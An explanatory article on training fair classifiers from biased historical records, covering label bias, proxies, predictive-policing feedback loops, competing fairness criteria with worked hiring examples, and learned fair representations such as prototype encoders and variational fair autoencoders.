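# Learning fair classifiers from biased historical data

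## What does it mean for historical records to be biased?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as loan applicants who are likely or unlikely to repay. Engineers rarely write its rules by hand. Instead, a learning algorithm adjusts the program until its predictions match the recorded outcomes of past cases as closely as possible. Banks, employers, hospitals and courts all use classifiers trained this way. The method works only as well as the records reflect what the institution wants to know, and they may reflect it badly for some groups of people. The records come from decisions made by loan officers, recruiters, doctors and police officers. Where those people were prejudiced, a classifier that fits the records well will reproduce their prejudice. Researchers in fair classification look for ways to train on such records without repeating it.

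A small set of symbols covers most of the field.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | protected attribute | a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which decisions should not unfairly depend |
| X | features | the other facts on file about a person |
| T | treatment | the past decision or action: a loan, a hire, a medical test |
| Y | recorded outcome | what happened, according to the archive |
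| Y* | true outcome | what the decision-maker wants to know |
| Z | fair representation | a transformed version of X, meant to keep useful information and lose information about A |
| U | hidden confounder | an unrecorded variable that influences both treatment and outcome |

The letters A, X, T and Y follow *Fairness through Causal Awareness* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2019). That paper uses Z for the hidden confounder, which can confuse readers moving between papers.

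### Four ways prejudice gets in

Some people never make it into the archive. In Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of photographs of skin conditions, 86% of the images show light skin. Lending leaves a similar hole, as de Bodt, Mulders and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness in machine learning*, point out: applicants whom a bank refused are scarce in its later repayment data. (They may still be on file with a blank where the outcome should be, which is a harder problem.)

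Underrepresentation probably gets blamed for more unfairness than it causes. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data in eight prediction tasks, then tested the models on both groups. They measured the gap in true positive rates, the share of actual positives that a model identifies. The gap rose from 0.09 to 0.11 when they removed every dark-skinned patient from the skin photographs. It widened by a statistically significant amount in only two of the eight tasks. A model can work well for a group missing from its training data if the features relate to the outcome in the same way for everyone, which was presumably more or less true in most of these datasets.

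Past decision-makers may also have treated the groups unequally. Suppose a hospital has a drug that raises the chance of recovery from 40% to 70%, and its doctors gave the drug to 80% of one group and 30% of the other. The recovery rates are then 64% and 49%. Every entry is accurate, but a model trained to predict recovery will still predict a lower chance of recovery for the second group, even though the gap exists only because fewer of its members received the drug.

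The recorded outcome can itself be wrong. A loan officer who undervalues applicants from one ethnic group writes "not creditworthy" beside the names of people who would have repaid, so Y and Y* differ for that group. This is called label bias. Features can also be biased. In *ProbLog4Fairness*, Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025) give the example of measuring job stability by "days worked in the past three years", which counts against women who took maternity leave.

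Finally, historical records can be accurate and still reflect injustice. In Adult, a widely used set of US census records, 31% of the men and 11% of the women earn more than $50,000. Unequal pay or blocked careers could have produced part of this gap even if every income was recorded correctly. Whether a lender should act on such a difference is a moral and legal question that better record-keeping will not settle.

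### Drug arrests as a record of drug crime

Police records can have several of these faults at once. A police department wants to know where drug crime happens (Y*), but it records where officers made drug arrests (Y). An officer has to be present to make an arrest, so Y depends on where the department sent its patrols (T). If patrols went mainly to Black neighbourhoods, the arrests will cluster there whatever the residents were doing.

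National figures for the United States fit this account. The Pew Charitable Trusts reported in 2022 that Black people made up 12% of American adults and 27% of adult drug arrests in 2019, down from 35% of arrests ten years earlier. Yet the 2022 federal survey, quoted by Drug War Facts, found nearly equal rates of past-year illicit drug use, at 26.7% among Black people and 25.8% among white people. The gap in arrests could have other explanations, since heavy users and users of certain drugs run a higher risk of arrest. *Epidemiology of drug arrests in the United States* gives more direct evidence because it compares only people who used drugs. Among 25,429 people who reported past-year illicit drug use in the federal survey in 2015–2019, Black respondents were more likely to have been arrested.

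The best-known local study, *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), compared the Oakland police department's drug arrests in 2010 with an estimate of drug use built from a national health survey and a synthetic population matched to the city. Estimated use was spread fairly evenly, but arrests were about 200 times as frequent in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as elsewhere. Lum and Isaac then fed the arrest records to the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold police departments daily forecasts of where crime would occur. In a simulation of 2011, the forecasts would have sent extra police to Black residents at roughly twice the rate for white residents.

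The estimate assumes that people commit drug crimes where they live, as Lum's own summary, HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), makes clear. Street dealing may not fit that assumption, though it would take a great deal of travel to explain a 200-fold difference. PredPol objected that it did not forecast drug crime at all. The company told Mic, for *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that officers can enforce drug laws selectively from one neighbourhood to the next. This is a fair defence of the product, but it concedes that drug-arrest records can reflect selective enforcement. The Oakland result concerns what a standard algorithm does with those records, and no police force had used it that way in the city.

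Predictions can also make later records worse. When Lum and Isaac assumed that officers find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sends them, and added those finds to the data, the forecasts increasingly concentrated on the same places. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) proved how far this feedback can go in a model with one officer and two districts. The model uses an urn containing balls of two colours, one for each district. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball of that colour.

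Say a visit turns up crime 10% of the time in the first district and 11% in the second, and the urn starts half and half. The first district's expected share of new balls is then

0.5 × 0.10 / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.11) = 0.476.

That happens to be correct, since the first district has about 48% of the crime. But as the first colour's share of the urn falls below one half, the officer draws it less often, finds less crime in that district, and adds even fewer balls of that colour. In the long run the second district gets every patrol, with probability 1. When the two crime rates are equal, the urn settles at a random split that depends only on the starting balls, so the officer never learns that the districts have the same crime rate. Crimes that residents report reduce the drift but do not eliminate it.

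### A hiring archive with one known fault

Real records often contain several kinds of error at once, and the true outcomes are unknown, so an invented example is easier to reason about. In this example, an employer has records of 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A = 0 and A = 1. In each group, 500 applicants are truly qualified (Y* = 1). Past raters labeled each applicant as qualified (Y = 1) or unqualified (Y = 0). They labeled everyone in group 0 correctly. In group 1, they labeled all the unqualified applicants correctly but marked 100 of the 500 qualified applicants as unqualified.

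| | Applicants | Truly qualified | Recorded as qualified | Recorded base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 0.50 |
| Group 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 400 | 0.40 |

The base rate is the share of a group whose outcome is positive. The true base rates are equal, at 0.50.

Let q(x) be the true probability that an applicant with features x is qualified. Suppose q(x) is the same in both groups and the raters' errors fell at random among the qualified members of group 1. A model trained on X, A and Y that fits the records perfectly will give a member of group 0 the score q(x) and a member of group 1 the score 0.8 × q(x). If the employer accepts everyone who scores at least 0.5, members of group 0 need a true probability of at least 0.5, while members of group 1 need at least 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. An applicant with a true probability of 0.6 is therefore accepted from group 0 but rejected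 from group 1, where the score is 0.48.

The harm can disappear when the features are very good. If they fully determine who is qualified, qualified people score 1.0 in group 0 and 0.8 in group 1, so all of them score above the threshold of 0.5. But the harm returns when places are scarce and the employer ranks people by score. With 600 interviews, the first 500 go to qualified members of group 0, and 500 equally qualified members of group 1 compete for the remaining 100.

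Testing the model on held-out records from the same archive will not reveal the fault. A classifier that identified exactly the 1,000 qualified people would score 95% on these records, because 100 of its 2,000 correct answers would count as mistakes.

Ceccon and colleagues ran nearly this experiment on real data. They flipped 20% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training set, left the test set alone, and measured the gap in true positive rates again. In the task of predicting income in Adult, the gap between men and women rose from 0.08 to 0.21. In a set of chest X-rays it rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The gap grew significantly in four of the eight tasks and hardly moved in some others, such as predicting who has a job. (The untouched labels stand in for the truth here, which is generous to datasets that may have had biased labels to begin with.)

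### Why deleting the protected attribute fails

The models in that experiment did not take the protected attribute A as an input. Deleting A before training is the remedy most people think of first, and researchers call it fairness through unawareness. It fails because of proxies, which are recorded features, such as a postcode, that partly reveal A.

In the hiring archive, suppose 80% of group 1 lives in the north of the city and 80% of group 0 in the south, and address is unrelated to qualification or to the raters' errors within either group. Suppose also that the other features identify the qualified people perfectly, and that the employer deletes A but keeps the postcode. Of the 500 qualified northerners, 400 belong to group 1. The raters passed 320 of them and all 100 from group 0, or 420 out of 500, so the model gives a qualified northerner a score of 0.84. In the south, the raters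 passed 80 of the 100 qualified people from group 1 and all 400 from group 0, so the score there is 0.96.

On average, qualified members of group 0 now score 0.936 and those of group 1 score 0.864. Deletion has shrunk the gap from 0.20 to 0.07, but the remaining gap still has a large effect when the employer ranks people. If the employer has 500 interviews to give, all go to applicants in the south, 400 of them in group 0 and 100 in group 1. The 100 qualified members of group 0 who live in the north also miss out. If there had been no proxy, every qualified applicant would have scored 0.9 and deletion would have worked.

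Proxies that strong are common. Ceccon and colleagues trained a second classifier to predict the protected attribute from the remaining features. They scored it by the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For sex, the score was 0.93 in Adult and 0.998 in the chest X-rays; for race in Compas, a set of American criminal records, it was 0.69. Flipped labels did the most damage where these scores were high, and removing the strongest proxies one by one reduced the damage. But an employer who removes every proxy may also lose much of the information that predicts Y*.

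PredPol also relied on unawareness. Its software used no data on race, which the company told critics "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations" (The Markup, 2021). The algorithm that Lum and Isaac ran on Oakland's arrests used only the type, place and time of past crimes, but place served as a proxy for race because the city was segregated.

### Where a correction can act

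De Bodt and colleagues sort the remedies by stage. Before training, the employer can change the data by having a new panel re-mark the rejected applicants, giving some records more weight, or removing information about A from the features. During training, engineers can change the algorithm's objective, for instance by penalising predictions that depend on A. Adriaensen and colleagues build the suspected error into training. In the hiring archive, their program would predict Y*, a rule would then turn 20% of group 1's positives into negatives, and only the result would have to match the records.

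After training, the employer can adjust the outputs, for example by moving one group's cut-off until the results meet a chosen fairness criterion. Here, dividing every group 1 score by 0.8 would exactly undo the raters' error. The employer needs to know each applicant's group to do this, so a firm that deleted A cannot make the correction. It also needs to know that the raters' error rate was one in five, which the records don't show. They could look exactly the same if only 400 members of group 1 had been qualified and the raters had made no errors.

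## What would make a classifier trained on such records fair?

Researchers have proposed several tests of whether a classifier is fair, and a classifier can pass one while failing another. Most are group criteria, which compare a statistic between two groups, such as the share of applicants accepted. Individual fairness compares pairs of people instead.

The formulas use two more symbols. S is the score a model gives a person, from 0 to 1. Ŷ is the decision, with Ŷ = 1 for a positive prediction such as an invitation to interview. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) is the probability of a positive prediction among members of group 0.

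### Equal acceptance rates

Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, holds when both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

In the hiring archive, an employer who interviews 450 of the 1,000 applicants in group 0 must also interview 450 of the 1,000 in group 1. An auditor can check this using only the decisions and the applicants' groups. The recorded outcome Y does not appear in the formula, so the raters' mistakes cannot distort the test. A classifier that used postcodes as a proxy to favour one group would fail the test, because it would still produce unequal rates.

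But parity does not restrict who gets chosen within each group. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, describe a firm that picks unqualified members of a disadvantaged group in order to build a case against hiring from it. Here, the employer could interview 400 qualified members of group 0 and 400 randomly chosen members of group 1, of whom only about 200 would be qualified. This would satisfy parity, but the disappointing interviews would go into the next archive as evidence against group 1. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, point out that this can happen without anyone intending it, whenever a model has too little training data on one group to tell its qualified members from the rest.

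They also object that parity rules out a perfect classifier when base rates differ. If 500 members of group 0 and 400 of group 1 really were qualified, an employer who interviewed exactly those 900 would violate parity. This objection is serious if the recorded difference is real, but in the invented archive it is not, so interviewing exactly the qualified people would satisfy parity.

### Equal error rates

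Hardt and colleagues proposed comparing only people who have the same outcome. Their main criterion, equalized odds, is

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1), for y = 1 and y = 0.

With y = 1, the formula requires equal true positive rates. With y = 0, it requires equal false positive rates, the share of actual negatives that the classifier wrongly accepts. Equal opportunity is a weaker criterion that keeps only the condition for y = 1.

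Suppose the employer interviews 400 of the 500 people in group 0 whom the raters passed, and 100 of the 500 whom they failed. Equal opportunity then requires it to interview 320 of the 400 people in group 1 whom the raters passed. Equalized odds also requires it to interview 120 of the 600 whom they failed.

A classifier that predicts Y perfectly passes both tests, so better predictions make them easier to meet. Equalized odds also gives firms a reason to collect better data on any group for which their model works badly, because otherwise they have to make it work equally badly for everyone and lose profit. In a simulation with American credit scores, Hardt and colleagues found that a lender kept 80% of its maximum profit under equalized odds, 93% under equal opportunity and 70% under parity. Equal opportunity reduces profit less partly because it ignores false positives, which is a weakness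 where a wrong acceptance does harm, as with a loan that the borrower cannot repay.

Both criteria can also fail to distinguish cases that many people would judge differently. Hardt and colleagues constructed two imaginary settings, which can be pictured as two lenders. One lender scores applicants on their financial history and then adds points for belonging to the favoured group. The other scores them on wealth alone, which differs between the groups. The statistics relating group, score and repayment are identical for the two lenders, so any test that uses only those three quantities must pass both or fail both. Equalized odds fails both. Telling the lenders apart requires assumptions about causes. Counterfactual fairness starts from such assumptions and requires that a decision would have been the same if the person had belonged to the other group.

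### Scores that mean the same thing

Calibration concerns the scores rather than the decisions. It requires that, for every score s and each group a,

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s.

If 50 members of group 1 receive a score of 0.8, about 40 of them should be recorded as "qualified", and the same should hold in group 0. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, defend this criterion by arguing that if a score of 0.8 meant a 90% chance in one group and a 70% chance in the other, an interviewer would have a reason to treat people with equal scores differently by group.

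For yes-or-no decisions, the nearest equivalent is predictive parity. It requires the same positive predictive value (PPV) in both groups, where PPV is the share of accepted people whose outcome is positive.

Calibration gives little protection by itself. An employer could give every member of group 0 a score of 0.50 and every member of group 1 a score of 0.40. Both scores match the recorded base rates, yet a cut-off of 0.5 would exclude all of group 1. The earlier model that sets a higher standard for group 1, by scoring its members at 0.8 times their true probability q(x), is also calibrated on the archive's records.

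### Why a classifier usually cannot pass every test

The conflict between these criteria became a public argument in 2016 over COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, with no recorded reoffence, COMPAS had rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, its developer, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that the two findings were compatible. Because the recorded reoffending rates differed, at 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, equally reliable ratings made unequal error rates unavoidable.

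The proof needs only counting. Take a group of N people with base rate p. It contains pN positives, and the classifier accepts TPR × pN of them, where TPR is the true positive rate. These true positives make up a share PPV of everyone accepted, so each one comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives on average. Dividing the number of false positives by the (1 − p)N actual negatives gives the false positive rate:

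FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. The recorded base rates in the hiring archive are 0.5 and 0.4. With PPV and TPR both at 0.8, the result is

Group 0: 0.5/0.5 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.20

Group 1: 0.4/0.6 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.13

In group 0, the employer accepts 400 people whom the raters passed and 100 of the 500 whom they failed. In group 1, the employer accepts 320 people whom the raters passed and 80 of the 600 whom they failed.

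The employer can choose which equality to give up. Matching the false positive rates at 0.13 while keeping PPV at 0.8 would lower the true positive rate in group 0 from 0.80 to 0.53. Keeping the true positive rate at 0.8 and the false positive rate at 0.2 in both groups would instead lower PPV in group 1 to 0.73. Chouldechova suggests that unequal PPV may be best in some settings. With COMPAS, matching the false positive rates at a fixed PPV would have meant missing about 70% of the black defendants who reoffended.

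Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. They asked for calibration in each group, and also for equal average scores across groups among the positives (call this average m₁) and among the negatives (m₀). Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to its number of positives, so the average score equals the base rate:

p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀ = p

Two groups with different base rates give two different equations, and only perfect prediction (m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0) solves both. When the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and have many solutions. All three conditions can therefore hold only with perfect prediction or equal base rates, and coming close to all three requires coming close to one of these cases. The equation also shows why equal average scores across groups conflict with calibration when base rates differ.

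Chouldechova's identity also allows predictive parity and equalized odds to hold together when PPV is 1. The false positive rate is then zero in both groups, even if the classifier misses many positives. For example, an employer could satisfy both criteria by accepting only the surest half of the qualified people in each group. Calibration rules out this case because it also applies to the people the employer turned away, and a larger share of them would be qualified in the group with the higher base rate.

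A panel of human interviewers faces the same limits. In the hiring archive, though, the conflict exists only because of the raters' errors. The true base rates are equal, and a classifier could meet all the group criteria at once if they were measured against Y*.

### Which tests inherit the errors in the records

An auditor normally has Y but not Y*. Suppose one employer interviews everyone the raters passed, and another interviews exactly the truly qualified people. The table shows what the auditor would calculate from the archive for each employer, with group 0 first.

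| Measured on the records | Employer copies the raters | Employer finds the truly qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 50% and 40% | 50% and 50% |
| True positive rate | 100% and 100% | 100% and 100% |
| False positive rate | 0% and 0% | 0% and 17% |
| Positive predictive value | 100% and 100% | 100% and 80% |

The employer who copies the raters passes equalized odds and predictive parity, while the employer who makes no mistakes fails both. Calibration gives the same perverse result if each employer's decisions serve as scores of 1 and 0. The 100 qualified people whom the raters wrongly failed count as false positives when the second employer interviews them. Equal opportunity passes both employers, so it misses the 100 qualified people whom the first one turns away. Only demographic parity tells the employers apart correctly. (The four-fifths rule, a looser standard in American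 employment practice, compares acceptance rates as a ratio, and the raters' 50% and 40% would just satisfy it.)

COMPAS has the same problem, because its outcome is a recorded reoffence and many offenders are never caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015 in which police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the police catch offenders from one group more often than from the other, error rates calculated from the records could mislead in either direction.

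Parity works here because the true base rates happen to be equal. It would have led to the same conclusion even if the raters had been right about everyone.

### Similar treatment for similar people

Group criteria constrain averages, which can hide unfair treatment within a group. If 100 black men, 100 black women, 100 white men and 100 white women apply for a job, an employer who accepts all the black men and white women and nobody else has accepted half of each race and half of each sex. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, describe methods that enforce a group criterion across very many overlapping subgroups. These methods catch such cases, but they still guarantee only an average within each subgroup.

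Dwork and colleagues start from pairs of people. In their definition of individual fairness, any two people x and x′ must satisfy

D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′).

Here d(x, x′) measures how different the two people are for the decision being made, M(x) is the set of probabilities the classifier gives x's possible outcomes, and D measures how far apart two such sets are. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of an interview may differ by at most 0.1. The definition uses probabilities because a strict cut-off treats people just above it differently from those just below, however alike they are.

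This would protect qualified applicants from being passed over for people chosen at random, which parity allows. But someone has to specify the distance d. Dwork and colleagues say this is among the hardest parts of their proposal, and suggest that a regulator might impose the measure or a civil rights organisation might propose one. Chouldechova and Roth reply that agreeing on a measure would require solving a difficult fairness problem, and they doubt whether individual definitions can be made practical.

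In the hiring archive, the right distance between two people would be the difference in their q(x), so two people with a true probability of 0.6 would get the same chance of an interview whatever their group. But the employer does not know q(x). If the employer instead measures distance by the scores learned from the records, and interviews each person with probability equal to their score, the condition holds exactly, yet 50% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 get interviews.

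Dwork and colleagues showed that when no two people are more than 1 apart, the largest gap in acceptance rates that individual fairness permits equals the earthmover distance between the groups. This is the smallest average distance by which one group's members would have to move for the two groups to look alike. If q(x) has the same distribution in both groups, the earthmover distance is 0 when d uses q(x), which guarantees parity, but 0.10 when d uses the learned scores. Individual fairness does not use Y, but the raters' errors can still affect it through d.

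### Two beliefs about the records

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, argue that the choice between fairness criteria depends on what one believes about how records relate to reality. They separate the qualities an employer cares about, such as knowledge of a job, from the evidence on file, such as years of experience. Since nobody can observe the qualities directly, the employer has to assume something about them.

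One possible assumption is "what you see is what you get", meaning that the records closely reflect people's real qualities. The other is "we're all equal", meaning that the groups are alike in those qualities and any gap in the records is a distortion. *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) applies both assumptions to the outcome being predicted. The first becomes Y = Y*, where Y is the recorded outcome and Y* is the true one. The second becomes P(Y* = 1 | A = 0) = P(Y* = 1 | A = 1), where A is the group.

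Friedler and colleagues proved that each belief supports a different remedy. If the records are accurate, treating people with similar records similarly is fair to people who really are similar. If the groups are alike, giving them equal outcomes avoids discrimination. Each remedy does harm when the other belief is true. Suppose the employer has 900 interviews and gives 450 to each group. If only 400 members of group 1 are qualified, 50 unqualified people from group 1 take places that qualified members of group 0 could have had. If 500 are qualified but the employer trusts the records, group 1 gets 400 interviews, 50 fewer than an equal split would have given it. Equalized odds, equal opportunity and calibration also depend on trusting the records, at least about the outcome, because they use Y as the measure of who deserved what.

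Evidence cannot always settle which belief to adopt, because "we're all equal" can also be a moral claim. A college may accept that applicants from two neighbourhoods differ in attainment, blame the difference on their schools, and decide to treat the groups as equal anyway. The mathematics is the same in either case. Both beliefs can also be false as factual claims, and for real archives they probably often are. Suppose 450 members of group 1 were qualified and the raters wrongly failed 50 of them. Parity would then overcorrect, and trusting the records would undercorrect.

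Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* that group and individual fairness unavoidably conflict when an engineer adjusts finished scores. If the scores are distributed differently in the two groups, any adjustment that removes the difference must give different results to some people who had the same score. Xu and Strohmer (2024) proved a stronger result for the most accurate such adjustment in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*. Under mild assumptions, it never satisfies a strict form of individual fairness unless the scores already had parity. Giving everyone the same score satisfies both kinds of fairness but is useless. A looser form of individual fairness, which lets similar people's results differ by up to a fixed tolerance, is sometimes compatible with full parity.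 When it isn't, it can still be compatible with a partial move towards parity.

If q(x) again has the same distribution in both groups of the hiring archive, the adjustment that changes the scores least, measured by squared differences, gives everyone a new score of 0.9 × q(x). Two applicants who both scored 0.48 then get 0.43 in group 0 and 0.54 in group 1. The strict rule forbids this difference, but a tolerance of 0.2 between people with almost identical scores would allow it. The adjustment ranks the two applicants correctly, because their true probabilities were 0.48 in group 0 and 0.60 in group 1.

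Binns (2019) argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that individual and group fairness do not conflict in principle, and that disputes between them come from unstated assumptions about a particular case. Binns imagines a man who is denied an interview after an employer adjusts its model, and who complains that women with very similar qualifications were invited. If the women's qualifications understate their ability, the candidates were not alike, and treating them differently does not violate individual fairness. If the qualifications are accurate, he has a case, and the employer would need some other reason for the adjustment, such as making up for unequal opportunities earlier in life.

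## How can a model learn a representation that hides group membership?

Proxies still reveal the protected attribute A after an employer deletes it, so researchers have tried to remove the information about A from all the features at once while keeping as much other information as possible. They train an encoder, an algorithm that turns each person's features X into a new set of numbers Z, called a fair representation. Anyone can then train an ordinary classifier on Z.

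A representation that hides group membership lets two parties divide the work. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) describes an impartial party that builds the encoder and a vendor that makes predictions from the encoded records. For example, a regulator might encode loan files before passing them to banks, which could then use any algorithm they liked without anyone having to inspect their models. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes an indifferent vendor, who cares only about accuracy, from an adversarial vendor, who wants to discriminate. Neither vendor can treat the groups differently if the encoded records contain nothing about group membership, provided that they don't also hold the original files.

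The two-party idea came from Dwork and colleagues, but their version required someone to specify the distance between people and couldn't encode people outside the original data. Zemel and colleagues used machine learning to solve both problems.

### Describing people by prototypes

Zemel and colleagues describe each person by how closely they resemble a set of K prototypes. A prototype v_k is an invented person with a value for every feature, and training determines those values. The encoder first measures the distance from a person x to each prototype:

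d(x, v_k) = Σ_i α_i (x_i − v_ki)²

The weight α_i sets how much feature i counts. The encoder then converts the distances into shares:

M_k(x) = exp(−d(x, v_k)) / Σ_j exp(−d(x, v_j))

The shares add up to 1, and the nearest prototype gets the largest. This is a soft assignment, because everyone belongs partly to every prototype. The K shares together make up Z. Each prototype also has a learned value w_k between 0 and 1, and a person's score is the average of these values, weighted by the shares:

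S(x) = Σ_k M_k(x) w_k

Training adjusts the prototypes, weights and values together to minimise a loss with three parts:

L = λ_z L_z + λ_x L_x + λ_y L_y

The parity loss L_z compares the groups' average shares, M̄_k(0) and M̄_k(1), for every prototype:

L_z = Σ_k |M̄_k(0) − M̄_k(1)|

The reconstruction loss L_x is the squared error from rebuilding each person's features as a mixture of prototypes, Σ_k M_k(x) v_k. Without it, the encoder could discard nearly all the information in those features. The prediction loss L_y grows as the scores move away from the recorded outcomes Y. Engineers choose the three λs that weight the losses.

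L_z limits the gap between the groups' average scores, even though it contains no prediction term. The average score in group a is Σ_k M̄_k(a) w_k, and the values w_k are the same for everyone, so groups with equal average shares also have equal average scores. If the shares differ, the gap in average scores is at most half of L_z, because every w_k is between 0 and 1.

The encoder can use different feature weights α_i for each group. Zemel and colleagues give the example of two communities, one in which economics grades predict success at university and another in which sporting achievement does. But whoever runs the encoder then has to know each person's group.

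### A case with two prototypes

Suppose each applicant in the hiring archive has just two features. The test result is 1 for qualified people and 0 for everyone else, and the address is 1 in the north of the city and 0 in the south. As before, half of each group is qualified, 80% of group 1 lives in the north, and 80% of group 0 lives in the south. All feature weights are 1.

Suppose training starts with one prototype at (1, 0), a qualified southerner, and the other at (0, 1), an unqualified northerner. A qualified southern applicant is at distance 0 from the first and distance 2 from the second, so their share of the qualified prototype is 1 / (1 + e⁻²) = 0.88. The table gives this share for every kind of applicant and shows how it changes if training moves the prototypes to (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5).

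| Share of the qualified prototype | Prototypes at (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Prototypes at (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, south | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Qualified, north | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Unqualified, south | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Unqualified, north | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Average in group 0 | 0.614 | 0.500 |
| Average in group 1 | 0.386 | 0.500 |

With the starting prototypes, the parity loss is 0.46. If the qualified prototype has the value 1 and the other has 0, each person's score is their share for the qualified prototype, and the groups' average scores differ by 0.23. Moving both prototypes to the middle of the city puts everyone's address equally far from both, so address no longer affects the shares and the parity loss falls to zero. But Z no longer records where anyone lives, so the average reconstruction error rises from 0.26 to 0.32. The move reduces the total loss if λ_z is large enough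 compared with λ_x.

A vendor trains a classifier on Z, using the archive's faulty labels. The raters passed 900 of the 1,000 qualified applicants. Because the vendor cannot tell northerners from southerners, every qualified applicant scores 0.9. When the employer deleted A but kept the postcode, qualified northerners scored 0.84 and qualified southerners 0.96. The encoder removed that gap even though nobody knew which labels were wrong.

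Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015) point out in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* that groups with equal averages can still differ. Suppose half of group 0 has a share of 1 in the qualified prototype and the other half has 0, while everyone in group 1 has 0.5. Both averages are 0.5 and the parity loss is zero, but a vendor could tell every applicant's group from these shares. If an employer interviewed everyone with a share of at least 0.5, half of group 0 and all of group 1 would get interviews. The impartial party could prevent this by picking one prototype at random for each person, using the shares as probabilities, and releasing only the result, but this would also discard useful information.

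### Results on credit, income and hospital records

Zemel and colleagues tested their method on three datasets:

| Dataset | People | Outcome to predict | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | good or bad credit | age |
| Adult | 45,222 | income above $50,000 | sex |
| Heritage Health | 147,473 | any days in hospital that year | age over 65 |

Discrimination was measured as the gap between the groups' average predictions. On all three datasets, the prototype method made this gap very small while keeping accuracy fairly high. A rival method that relabelled the training data did well on Adult but considerably worse on Heritage Health. Logistic regression with a fairness penalty was more consistent, though it did not match the prototype method overall. The prototype method also gave similar people the most similar predictions.

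The Heritage Health result may be less impressive than it looks, because a classifier that gives everyone the same answer cannot discriminate between groups. Only 15% of the patients were admitted to hospital, and when Louizos and colleagues ran their own tests on this dataset, every classifier seemed to predict no admission for everyone.

In the Adult test data, the largest gap between men's and women's average shares of any prototype was 0.0027. Zemel and colleagues concluded that the representation had lost essentially all information about sex. When they tried to predict the protected attribute from the shares, accuracy had fallen well towards the level of random guessing. But their predictor was linear, so its average output in each group depended only on the average shares, which training had already equalised. It therefore could not have detected the kind of difference that Louizos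 and colleagues describe.

Zemel and colleagues also checked whether a second vendor could reuse the representation. They removed age from Adult's features, trained the encoder with income as the outcome, and then trained a linear classifier to predict age from Z. Its accuracy was less than 7% lower than that of a classifier trained on the original features, and its discrimination between men and women was more than 97% lower. Z therefore kept enough information for a task it wasn't trained for. The drop in discrimination is less surprising, because equal average shares guarantee it for any linear classifier.

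### Matching whole distributions

Louizos and colleagues replaced the prototypes with an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder compresses X into Z and a decoder rebuilds X from Z. They also gave A to the decoder, so that it could rebuild X without having to recover A from Z.

Their autoencoder is variational, which means that the encoder gives each person a bell curve of possible values for Z instead of a single value. In its simplest form, training maximises

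E[log p(x | z, a)] − KL(q(z | x, a) ‖ p(z)).

The expression E[log p(x | z, a)] rewards accurate reconstruction. The KL term measures how far a person's bell curve q is from a standard curve p(z), which is the same for both groups. Pulling everyone towards the same curve discourages differences between the groups, but it does not rule them out.

Training a representation to predict the recorded outcome Y can reintroduce differences between groups. If group membership A is correlated with Y, an encoder trained only to reconstruct the features X may lose the information needed to predict Y. Louizos and colleagues therefore built Y into the model. But in the Adult dataset, men are more likely to have high incomes, so any representation that predicts income well also helps to predict sex.

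To counter this, they added a penalty called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures the distance between the two groups' distributions of Z. It compares people in pairs, using a similarity k(z, z′) = exp(−γ‖z − z′‖²) that is 1 for identical people and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

MMD² = (average k within group 0) + (average k within group 1) − 2 × (average k between the groups)

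With this measure of similarity, the penalty is zero only when the two distributions are identical. In the example where half of group 0 had a share of 1, half had 0, and everyone in group 1 had 0.5, setting γ = 1 gives

0.684 + 1 − 2 × 0.779 = 0.126.

The penalty therefore detects a difference that the parity loss missed.

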